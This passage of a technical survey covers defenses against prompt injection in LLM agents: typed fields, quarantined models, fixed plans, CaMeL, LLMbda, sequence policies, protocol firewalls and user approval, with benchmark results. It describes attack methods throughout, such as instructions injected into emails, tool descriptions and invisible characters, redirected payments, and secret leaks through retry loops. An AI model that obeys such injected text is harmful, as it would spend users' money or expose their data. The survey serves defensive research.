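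The paper's security tests don't cover this case. They use recursive definitions, excessive nesting, oversized expansions and attempts to redefine core words, all of which the parser or the template system can stop. O'Connor says that CBCL guarantees safe syntax but not agreement about meaning, and that what agents do with a message is outside its scope. That limit is consistent with the claim about the parser, but not with presenting CBCL as an answer to a worm that exploited language models.

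CoordX's entries have a stricter format but the same gap. An entry can include a text field, and the set of all strings is a regular language, so an injection in that field passes the check.

CBCL's separation holds when ordinary software reads the string. A calendar that reads `"2027-03-14"` as a date won't follow instructions put in its place, and it can reject a string that isn't a date. O'Connor suggests adding typed parameters to dialects, which would keep messages within the same language class. The travel dialect could then require a date in `check-in`, so the parser would reject an English sentence there before any model read it.

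## Typed fields and fixed plans

A date field that accepts only dates cannot pass on an English sentence. In the hotel errand, the software can therefore write the `add_event` call in advance and leave only the date to a quarantined model. This model reads the email but has no tools, and it may return only values of types the developer has chosen. An injection that takes it over completely can only change the date.

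### How much a field lets the sender decide

Whoever controls a field with *n* possible values can choose among *n* outcomes. In information theory, this is a choice of log₂ *n* bits:

| What the quarantined model may return | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of four options | 4 | 2 |
| A date in the next year | 365 | 8.5 |
| Any date in the small date grammar | 3,720,000 | 21.8 |
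| A string of 200 printable characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 |

Bits add up across fields and messages. If a model answers one yes/no question about each of ten emails, the senders control ten bits between them.

However, the number of bits an attacker controls doesn't measure the harm they can do. If a single bit decides whether an agent pays a $20,000 invoice, an attacker who controls that bit can make the agent lose the money. An attacker who controls all 1,300 bits of a title in a private calendar may only be able to write something rude.

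A developer should therefore look at the worst value a field permits. If *V* is the set of permitted values and *h*(*v*) is the harm that value *v* would do, the attacker can cause at most

max *h*(*v*), for *v* in *V*

Removing values from *V* never raises this maximum, and lowers it only if the most harmful values are removed. Suppose a payment field accepts whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $1,024, so it can hold 10 bits. Lowering the limit to $128 removes only three bits but cuts the worst loss per payment from $1,024 to $128.

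### Agents that pass only numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents on this principle in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A privileged model chooses the actions, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model may send the privileged one only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. It can also fill opaque variables, which ordinary software can copy into a calendar entry but the privileged model can't read.

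This goes further than the hotel example, because the privileged model sees the values before it chooses its next action. Jacob and colleagues argue that numbers and fixed choices can't contain an instruction. For numbers, this is true only if their size is limited, since a long enough number can encode any text. Even a 64-bit integer can hold nine printable characters, though the privileged model seems unlikely to decode the number and then obey the result. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent such attacks, and a developer could also restrict every number to a small range.

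They built an ordinary and a defended version of three agents:

- The shopping agent bought products from a simulated store. Its quarantined model gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model saw only the median scores and the number of reviews.
- The calendar agent arranged meetings by email. Its quarantined model turned the other person's messages into a list of standard time slots.
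- The bug-fixing agent repaired real open-source programs. Its quarantined model read the bug report and returned the type of bug, from a list of about 50, with the file and line numbers of suspicious code.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, defended | Successful attacks, ordinary | Successful attacks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
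| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost nothing, because a score or a time slot contains nearly everything they need from the text. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to losing the explanations in bug reports, which often matter for the repair. They had already tried to recover some of that information by having a planning model write three repair plans from the safe values alone and a model that had read the report choose one. That choice passes on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits.

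The defended agents can still be deceived, which Jacob and colleagues treat as a separate problem. In the shopping test, the attacker wanted to prevent a sale, and a hijacked quarantined model could still give the product a score of 0. Taking the median score makes one bad score nearly harmless, and the test put an injection in only one review per product. An attacker who wrote most of the reviews could lower the median without any injection. The bug-fixing agent also needs a clean code repository, because the line numbers direct the privileged model to particular code, and a comment in that code could contain an instruction.

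### Strings that contain another language

Some string fields hold programs. The schema for `run_sql(query)` may describe `query` as a string, but the database interprets it as SQL. Similarly, `run_command(command)` passes its string to a shell, the program that executes typed commands. SQL and the shell's language both have grammars, but these schemas only require a string, so a command that deletes everything is valid.

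The safest remedy is to replace the string with typed parameters:

```
bookings_between(start: date, end: date)
```

The developer writes the SQL for this tool once, with placeholders for the two dates. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends such templates for agents that need only a fixed list of actions.

If users ask questions that no list of templates could cover, the developer can define a safe part of SQL instead:

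```
query  → "SELECT " column " FROM bookings WHERE " column " = " value
column → "hotel" | "check_in" | "price"
value  → number | date
```

No query in this language can delete anything or read another table. To avoid a parser differential, the application should parse the model's query with this grammar and send the database a new query generated from the parse tree. A database account with read-only access to one table adds a second safeguard.

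A shell is much harder to restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that can use only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, gives a rule that forbids uploading a copy of a certain data file unless the copy has since been rewritten. The policy can state this rule directly if the agent has separate typed tools for writing and copying files, but can only approximate it if the agent has a general shell tool, because every event is then a command string.

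Even the `body` of an email may contain a second language. Some programs display text with links and images, and loading an image can send data to whoever chose its address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that an injected model could hide private data in non-printing characters. Restricting the field to plain text without links or non-printing characters removes both dangers, but the field still contains English sentences.

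### Choosing the actions before reading the email

In Jacob and colleagues' design, typed values still influence which action the privileged model takes next. A stricter design has the model choose its actions before anything reads the untrusted text. Willison proposed a version of this, usually called the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. The privileged model reads the user's request and plans the tool calls. When a step needs something from an email, the privileged model calls a quarantined model to find it, and ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model can write a `send_email` call with `$VAR` as an argument, but only the software looks up the contents.

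Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this as one of six patterns. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it sees any results | The arguments of those calls |
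| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | The contents of those values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The request made from the prompt, but not the reply |

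Context minimization deals with untrusted users, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. The other patterns deal mainly with documents and tool results.

A fixed plan protects the choice of actions better than their contents. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a tool call, but it can rewrite the message.

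How much usefulness an agent loses under a fixed plan depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because untrusted messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use one query's result to decide whether to run another.

These plans are only as trustworthy as the information the planner reads, which usually includes tool descriptions written by other companies. *ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, therefore splits planning into two stages. The planner first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, using invented tools such as "file reader" and "email sender". The system then matches these to installed tools and, before running anything, checks that the plan sends no information anywhere the user's rules forbid. ACE blocked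 every attack in two standard benchmarks and completed more than 80% of the tasks in a test of ordinary tool use.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing a tool before installing it isn't enough. It describes two email tools with identical code. One tool's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, and the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. A review that can't distinguish the two must either trust both or keep checking both at every call. Just before a call runs, software can compare the actual arguments with what the user authorized.

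### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a program and tracks where every value comes from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until this work.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the hotel's check-in date and email it to a colleague, Ana. In simplified notation, the program might be:

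```python
email = read_email("Hotel Aurora")
date  = ask_quarantined("When is check-in?", email, type="date")
send_email("ana@example.com", date)
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't read the hotel's email and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls `read_email`.
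3. On the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns a date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The email came from the hotel, and the date inherits that label because the model got it from the email. Ana's address came from the user.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy for that tool. A policy might require the recipient's address to come from the user, as Ana's did. If the program had taken the address from the email, the interpreter could block the call or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

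Tracking labels this way is called information-flow control. It covers the case a fixed plan misses, where the planned call is right but an attacker supplies a dangerous argument.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with CaMeL's policies switched off and then on. The 16 tasks and nine injections make 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs a call or a file that the plan would never include, so the fixed plan should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attacker might succeed by changing the arguments of planned calls. Garby and colleagues ran each task three times, although some of the attacked runs with CaMeL didn't finish.

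| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks stopped, of the 97 pairs | Attacks stopped, of the 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

Without policies, only five attacks succeeded in 622 runs. With policies on, none succeeded, but CaMeL completed little more than half as many tasks. It completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. In the lost tasks, the user typically wants untrusted data to reach a sensitive tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the payee's account number comes from that file.

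Both failures among the 97 pairs occurred when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The plan was fixed, but it was an interpreter that ran the file as its program. LangSec's first premise explains the failure well, since the file could now invoke any tool that the plan could call.

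Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One involved a payment described in a document, a kind of attack that CaMeL's designers had placed out of scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret, but not when the program skips the change, which can reveal just as much. The retry loop is another gap, because it runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that keeps retrying could leak that secret one bit at a time.

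### LLMbda and its machine-checked guarantee

To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved its security in Lean. An LLMbda program can send a message to a model, copy a conversation, or clear it. A programmer can build a quarantined model in a line or two by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and giving it the email. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation.

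The proof establishes a form of noninterference. Suppose two runs begin with the same trusted data but different emails from the hotel. Let *μ*(*r*) and *ν*(*r*) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with the trusted result *r*. The theorem guarantees that there is a third function *ω* with

*μ*(*r*) ≤ *ω*(*r*) and *ν*(*r*) ≤ *ω*(*r*) for every *r*, and total *ω* ≤ 1

If both runs always finish, *μ* and *ν* each add up to 1, so both must equal *ω*, and the email has no effect on the trusted results. If the runs sometimes fail to finish, the statistical distance between *μ* and *ν* is at most the average of their failure rates. For example, if the failure rates are 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 3%.

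The theorem holds for every LLMbda program, including programs that a model writes and runs during execution. Like Ray and Ligatti's test for code interference, it concerns what changes when only the untrusted input changes, but the theorem covers all trusted results.

Applied strictly, this would make many tasks impossible. LLMbda therefore has an operation called `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. In Garby and colleagues' example, an agent sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. If there are *n* categories, the sender gains at most log₂ *n* bits of influence. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing a value can't leak secrets, even if the value shouldn't have been trusted.

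Their own agent, Randori, writes a program, tests it on a made-up bank account until it works, and only then runs it on the real one. Error messages from the test runs contain no outside data, so they can't carry an injection back to the planner. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs on the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in the same case, where the user asked Randori to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without `endorse`, the two models tested resisted every attack but completed fewer tasks, with Qwen3.7-plus falling from 36 to 30 and MiMo-v2.5 from 31 to 26.

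These completion rates come from only 16 different tasks, so their margins of error are about 20 percentage points. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its lead over CaMeL with policies enabled is partly due to more lenient rules. The proof holds regardless of the benchmark results, but only if developers label data sources correctly and put checks in the sensitive tools. It also doesn't prevent a planner from endorsing too much.

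### Rules for sequences of calls

A fixed plan permits one program, while a policy can permit many sequences of tool calls and let the agent choose among them. If each call is treated as a symbol, a sequence of calls is a string, so a developer can describe the permitted sequences with a regular expression.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include `list_transactions` and `send_money`, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. In simplified notation, a Sapien policy is tighter:

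```
list_transactions@h . send_money(to = a sender in h, amount = an amount in h)
```

The dot means "then", and `@h` saves the result of the call under the name `h`. The engine compiles this into an automaton that at first permits only `list_transactions`. It then permits `send_money` if the recipient and the amount appear in last week's transactions, and after that it permits nothing. This blocks payments to strangers, but an attacker who sent the user a dollar last week would appear in those transactions.

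A language model writes a new policy for each task. Its only inputs are the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions injected into an email can't change the policy. If the request tells the agent to follow a document, such as a to-do list, the policy can leave a gap for the engine to fill after the agent has read the document.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that the attacker controls every call the agent proposes, then checking whether any permitted sequence of calls would carry out the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it. A vague request still produces a loose policy, and a hijacked agent can leak information through the order in which it makes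 permitted calls.

Other systems express the same idea in different notations. *Trident* (2026) describes automata that store typed values and check the labels on each call as well as its arguments. At most one transition may match any call, so the automaton is deterministic, as LangSec recommends for parsers. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks rules such as "authenticate first" while the model is still writing the call. *MENTOR* (2026) can also mask the tokens of forbidden calls, which extends constrained decoding from the form of a call to its place in a sequence.

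Shawn Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which policies such a gate can enforce. The gate must allow or block each call before it runs, stopping every violation without interfering with any sequence of calls that obeys the policy. Ray proved that a gate with accurate information can do this only for safety policies, whose every violation shows up after finitely many calls. The gate also needs enough memory to recognize which sequences are still acceptable.

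A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets both conditions. With a limit of $500, the gate allows payments of $300 and $150, then blocks a payment of $100 because the total would be $550. The gate needs one running total per recipient per day. A rule that the agent must send nothing after the user revokes its access also meets both conditions.

No gate can enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because the gate has to decide on the payment before the confirmation happens. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it. The developer could instead require a confirmation before every payment, which a gate can enforce.

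Rules about meaning are weaker still. To enforce "never email personal data to an unapproved address", the gate needs a judge that recognizes personal data. That judge will make mistakes, so Ray's result about exact enforcement no longer applies. Making the judge stricter catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate emails.

### Judging a program before it runs

A gate checks calls one at a time. If an agent submits a whole program, as in CaMeL, a designer might prefer to approve or reject it before it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proved that no set of rules can do this perfectly when programs can express any computation and every approval must come with machine-checkable evidence.

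The argument uses a program that tries to solve a puzzle and performs a forbidden action if it finds a solution. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Being able to confirm that every safe program of this kind is safe would therefore settle every such puzzle and solve the halting problem. Violations are easier to confirm, because running the program long enough reveals any forbidden action. For confidentiality, and for the requirement that a program always answers eventually, no rulebook can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

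A time limit makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that calls the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. A checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on this program, so it can do little better than run the program in a sandbox.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running each for 128 steps missed none. Test runs still offer little protection against an attacker, who can delay the forbidden action for as long as necessary.

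The theorem still leaves room for useful checkers. Let *O* be the programs that a checker must accept, *P* the programs that are safe, and *A* the programs that it accepts. It does its job if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

For an assistant, *O* might contain only plans with no loops and at most ten calls to listed tools. Software can recognize such plans easily and examine every path through them. The checker will reject some safe programs, but the developer never needed those. This applies LangSec's advice to the agent's plans instead of its inputs.

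The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that monitors a program as it runs, because the gate can block a forbidden action when the program attempts it. LLMbda's programs can express any computation, and nobody could certify all the secure ones in advance, but its interpreter acts as such a gate and stops a run when the labels don't permit the next step.

### Information flow and formal languages

One could object that fixed plans and labels come from information-flow control and owe nothing to LangSec. The history supports this. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of secure information flow in 1976, and operating-system designers separated privileged from unprivileged processes long before language models existed. LLMbda's main theorem also makes no assumption about the parser that turns a model's response into code, so the labels hold whatever the parser produces.

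Labels also let an interpreter distinguish between two identical `send_email` calls, which no recognizer can do. If only one call has arguments from the user, an interpreter that tracks origins can allow that call and block the other.

A label doesn't limit what a value can contain. A date from the hotel and a long letter from the hotel have the same label, but the date is reasonable to endorse because of its type. When CaMeL's policies were on, the labels blocked many tasks that users wanted done. Randori recovered some such tasks by endorsing untrusted values, which is safest when the values come from a small set.

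Labels also don't show what code in an embedded language does. If a model combines a user's question with an email to write an SQL query, the label marks the query as partly untrusted, but finding out whether it deletes a table requires parsing it. Like any other permission check, a label check can also fail if the tool parses the arguments differently from the interpreter that checked them.

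## Tasks that need free text

The hotel errand suits typed fields because the user needs only a date from the email. In other tasks, a model or a person has to read free text, and a schema covers less of what can go wrong. The user may ask for a summary of the email or tell the assistant to do whatever the hotel wants. The assistant may also have to navigate the hotel's website, use a tool that another company describes in English, or ask the user to approve a reply.

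### Summaries and replies

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the hotel's email and send the summary to a colleague, Ana. A quarantined model can write the summary, and ordinary software can put it in the `body` of a `send_email` call. The schema and the fixed plan still prevent an injection from adding a recipient or a second call.

LangSec's advice to choose the weakest language sufficient for the task doesn't help with the body. A summary may need almost any sentence, so the weakest sufficient language is nearly all plain text, and its recognizer accepts injections as well as booking confirmations. An injection in the summary can then reach the next reader's assistant. If Ana has one, it receives the summary as an email from a colleague, without the label that marked the text as the hotel's.

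One approach is to pass less text to the agent. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have the model state before each tool call what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. The model then extracts only that data from the result. An agent that looks up a contact's email address never sees the comments stored in the same record.

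Yu and colleagues accept that a summary needs the whole email. For such cases they add a check that shows the text to a model and watches whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the passage that prompted the call. The table gives their results on AgentDojo, with attack rates for the strongest of three standard attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, extraction | Tasks completed, extraction and check | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, extraction and check |
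|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

Nearly all the attacks failed, but many ordinary tasks failed too. Qwen3-32B was the best of the three models without a defense, but the defense cut its successes by almost half. Its longer reasoning helped it extract data, but also made it mistake harmless text for an attack and delete information the task needed.

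These are test results rather than guarantees, because a model extracts the values and applies the format. A false value can also have the right format. If a contact record gives the wrong address for a doctor the user wants to pay, the address passes and the money goes to the wrong person.

### Converting messages to a closed protocol

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, keep the sender's English away from the assistant altogether. Their assistant plans trips, looks for housing and arranges insurance by talking to other companies' agents. A "firewall" handles each incoming message in three steps:

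1. A model translates the message into a fixed set of fields.
2. Ordinary software checks every field against its type or its list of permitted values, and deletes everything else.
3. The software replaces names that nobody could list in advance, such as a hotel's, with labels like `hotel_1`. It restores the names when the assistant writes back.

An offer of a room at "about 145 euros a night, from the 15th to the 18th of March" might become:

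```json
{
  "hotel": "hotel_1",
  "price_per_night": 145.0,
  "requested_dates": "2027-03-15 to 2027-03-18"
}
```

The protocol has no field for a general message or request. An injection that hijacks the translating model can therefore only put wrong values in valid fields. This is LangSec's design with a translator added in front of the recognizer, which treats the translator's output as untrusted input. A second firewall makes the user's private details vaguer before they reach the assistant, so that a home address becomes "the Paris area".

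Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the two firewalls against 864 attacks. With GPT-5, attempts to manipulate the assistant succeeded 60.4% of the time without firewalls and 3.4% with them. For attempts to extract private information, the rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2%. In the travel tests, the conversion to fields by itself cut successful manipulation from 55.3% to 1.1%.

The assistants lost little usefulness. During those manipulation attempts, GPT-5 covered 97.0% of the required parts of its travel tasks with both firewalls and 95.4% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage fell from 90.3% without the firewalls to 86.9% with them. The defense does take preparation, since each kind of task needs its own protocol of 112 to 217 fields. A model drafts these protocols from records of harmless conversations.

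About three quarters of the manipulation that still succeeded was upselling, mostly in insurance. An agent offers an add-on the customer doesn't need, and the offer fits the protocol because add-ons are a normal part of insurance. An agent can also invent a price. The conversion may make a false offer harder to spot, because it removes the pushy wording that could have made the assistant suspicious.

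The method depends on a narrow subject. Abdelnabi and colleagues rule it out for a search assistant, which must read whatever websites say. They also expect difficulties in programming and open-ended collaboration, where many fields would have to hold free text. Ana's summary has the same problem, because the conversion would keep dates and prices but would probably have no field for an apology about building work next door.

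A controlled natural language puts the restriction on the sender instead. It is a form of English, or another human language, with a limited vocabulary and grammar, like the simplified English of aircraft maintenance manuals. Some controlled languages are strict enough for software to parse. One for hotels might begin like this:

```
message → "Your room is ready from " date "."
        | "Please confirm your arrival on " date "."
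        | "Please pay " amount " by " date "."
```

Anyone can read these sentences, and a parser can turn each one into typed fields without a model. But hotels would have to agree to write this way, and the assistant would have to reject everything else.

Experience with formal languages for software agents isn't encouraging. According to *CBCL*, two early languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, defined the types of message but not their content, and users' extensions grew into incompatible dialects. CBCL prevents uncontrolled extensions but still allows quoted English as content. Even a sentence that follows all the rules of a controlled language can come from someone with no right to give orders, because "Please pay 300 euros by Friday" is equally grammatical from a hotel and from an impostor.

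### "Do what this email asks"

Some users want the assistant to follow instructions in an email. If the user says "do what the hotel asks", the assistant is doing what its developer designed it to do when it follows the hotel's email, and an injected request leads it through the same states as a genuine one. This case doesn't fit LangSec's third premise, that an attack puts a program into states nobody designed. The schema still limits the assistant to well-formed calls to the tools it has.

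Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website. The agent should obey the line about the oven temperature, even though a stranger wrote it, but not a line on the same page that tells it to send out the user's data. Both lines are commands in ordinary English, so the agent can't tell them apart by grammar.

Their definition of security therefore judges an action together with its circumstances. These are the user's request, the steps taken so far, the agent's memory, the state of the outside world, the sources that have proved their identity, and the permissions. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

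1. The agent may pursue the user's goal, and its steps so far serve that goal.
2. The new action serves the goal too.
3. The instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources, or the action serves the goal anyway.
4. The action sends information only where the permissions allow.

Whether an email belongs to a formal language depends only on the email, not on circumstances such as the user's request. But if an email says "Please confirm by replying to this email", the agent should reply if the user has said "do what the hotel asks", and should not reply if the user wanted only the check-in date. A recognizer that is given only the email returns the same answer for both requests, so it is wrong for one of them.

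A developer could join the user's request, the email and the proposed call into one string and define a language of acceptable combinations. But the developer would then have to write a grammar that specifies when an action serves a person's goal. Siu and colleagues assign that question to an "oracle", an ideal function that real systems can only approximate, for example by asking another language model.

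Their definition is also logically flawed because condition 2 already requires the action to serve the goal, so condition 3 can never fail on its own. In one of their examples, a recipe website tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use for the ingredients. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet they also say that the purchase serves the goal, so it meets conditions 2 and 3 as written. A better definition would record which choices the user has left to the website, such as the oven temperature but not the payment card.

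Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) that attacks generally succeed more often when the user lets outside text determine the agent's action. Some defenses that restrict the agent's tools were an exception. For many such requests, they limited the agent to read-only tools, which stops the attack but also prevents the agent from doing what the user asked.

*Trident* acknowledges that no policy can always tell the user's intent from the attacker's when the whole request is "Do what Jane's email says". A policy can do more when the user supplies part of the answer. In the paper's main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to deal with it, pay from the team account and tell the manager when it is done.

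Before any model reads that email, a separate model chooses rules for the task from a list written by the company's administrator. This model receives only trusted text, and it can tighten the rules but not loosen them. The payment rule allows one payment of at most $5,000, to an account number from the company's own records, so an injection with new bank details cannot redirect the payment. The email can still influence which of three known suppliers gets paid, and how much, because no trusted record contains the amount. If the user had written "at most $2,500", the rule could have used that limit and halved the worst possible loss.

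### Plans that depend on what the agent finds

LangSec requires a program to recognize its entire input before acting on any of it. An agent browsing a website can't do this, because it has to click something before it can read the next page. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) that errors cause the same problem even without an attack. A fixed plan can fail because a software package is missing, and nobody can list in advance every file an agent will need while it looks for a bug.

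Older tests mostly missed this problem, since only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan partway through. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that all require one. The tasks involve shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands, and take about seven steps on average. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in. The results with GPT-4o were:

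| Defense | How it works | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32 of 60 | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 33 of 60 | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 6 of 60 | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the tools at the start | 5 of 60 | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program at the start | 0 of 60 | 0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 4 of 60 | 1.7% |
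| DRIFT | Makes a plan and lets a model approve changes | 18 of 60 | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because its program can't change after the agent has read a page. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were needed later. PIGuard couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from injections. Meta-SecAlign's retrained Llama model had the best balance, completing 33 tasks while 9.0% of attacks succeeded, but a developer who needs a guarantee can't rely on training.

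Agents in these tests often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them not to. The counts therefore leave out tasks that a design would have finished after asking one sensible question.

Information-flow labels don't solve the problem either. In an ordinary program, a decision based on untrusted data affects one branch, which then ends. An agent that replans after every step has no such end point, so every later action would inherit the untrusted label. *Trident* predicts the task would stall within a few steps.

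Its alternative is to ration what the planning model learns. The planner can ask a quarantined model questions that have a fixed list of answers, such as whether a page requires a login. Ordinary software charges each answer to a budget *β*, measured in bits. A second budget, *σ*, covers signals such as a failed query or a refused call, because an attacker could cause these deliberately. If everything else stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most

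2^(*β* + *σ*)

sequences of visible actions. With budgets of six and two bits, that is 256 sequences, and every call in them must still obey the administrator's rules. Lean has checked the proof.

On a new set of 45 tasks, the system completed only 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model, though on average this was more than any other defense in the comparison. Fixed lists of answers also work only for situations that somebody foresaw. If an error message is new, the quarantined model can only answer "other", which hardly helps the planner choose its next step.

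Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge whether a proposed change of plan is malicious, but would show it only a structured description of the change, not the page. This gives an attacker less room to influence the model's judgment, which can still be wrong.

### Tool descriptions

Even a tool with a strict schema comes with an English description, which the model reads before it chooses a call. LangSec checks input against a specification. The description is part of the tool's specification, but it is also input with no specification of its own, and it comes from the company whose tool the developer wants to check.

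The schema still guarantees the fields and types of each call, but not that the tool does what its description says. Siu and colleagues give the example of a shopping tool that accepts a correct order, sends the goods to an attacker's address and returns a false confirmation.

*Trident* assumes that attackers can't alter the tools. Its planning model and the model that chooses its rules both read the tool definitions, so a misleading description would reach both. ACE avoids this at first by planning with invented tools, but it must still match each one, such as an "email sender", to a real tool, and it may have only the supplier's description to rely on.

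*CBCL* offers a partial substitute for descriptions. Whoever writes a dialect can attach examples that pair a message in the new vocabulary with the core message it should become. An agent that receives the dialect can run the examples itself. In the travel dialect, it could confirm that `check-in` becomes a request for a new calendar event, but not that the calendar will add the event and do nothing else.

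### Asking a person

When software can't tell whether a tool call serves the user, it can ask the user. The user and the model then both read the same text, but LangSec's requirement that two parsers agree is hard even to state here, because a person doesn't read English by a written grammar. The user and the model may not even see the same characters. Von Hippel and Miyazono cite an attack that put characters invisible to people in configuration files for AI systems, which led the systems to write malicious code.

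A schema can prevent this trick by forbidding invisible characters, and the application can show the recipient and amount exactly as it will send them. But neither measure makes a person notice one harmful sentence in a long email. The canonical-form test for programs doesn't help, because it requires each reader to write back exactly what it has understood.

In *Trident*, fixed rules determine when to ask the user for approval. The user sees the exact tool call, with untrusted text in quotation marks and labeled as untrusted. An approval covers only that call and can't override the administrator's limits, so even a user who has been fooled can't approve a payment to an unknown account. None of the tested attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the requests.

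People may be less careful in daily use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. An agent that asked for approval at every step would need about seven approvals for a typical task in the 60-task test. Xiang and colleagues note that people already follow online troubleshooting instructions without checking them, so a user might well approve a malicious software package that seems to fix the problem.

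Some clarifying questions are worth interrupting the user to ask. For example, if a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, even a perfect model couldn't know what that person considers urgent. The assistant can ask before it opens any email, so no attacker's text can influence the answer.

### Narrowing the task

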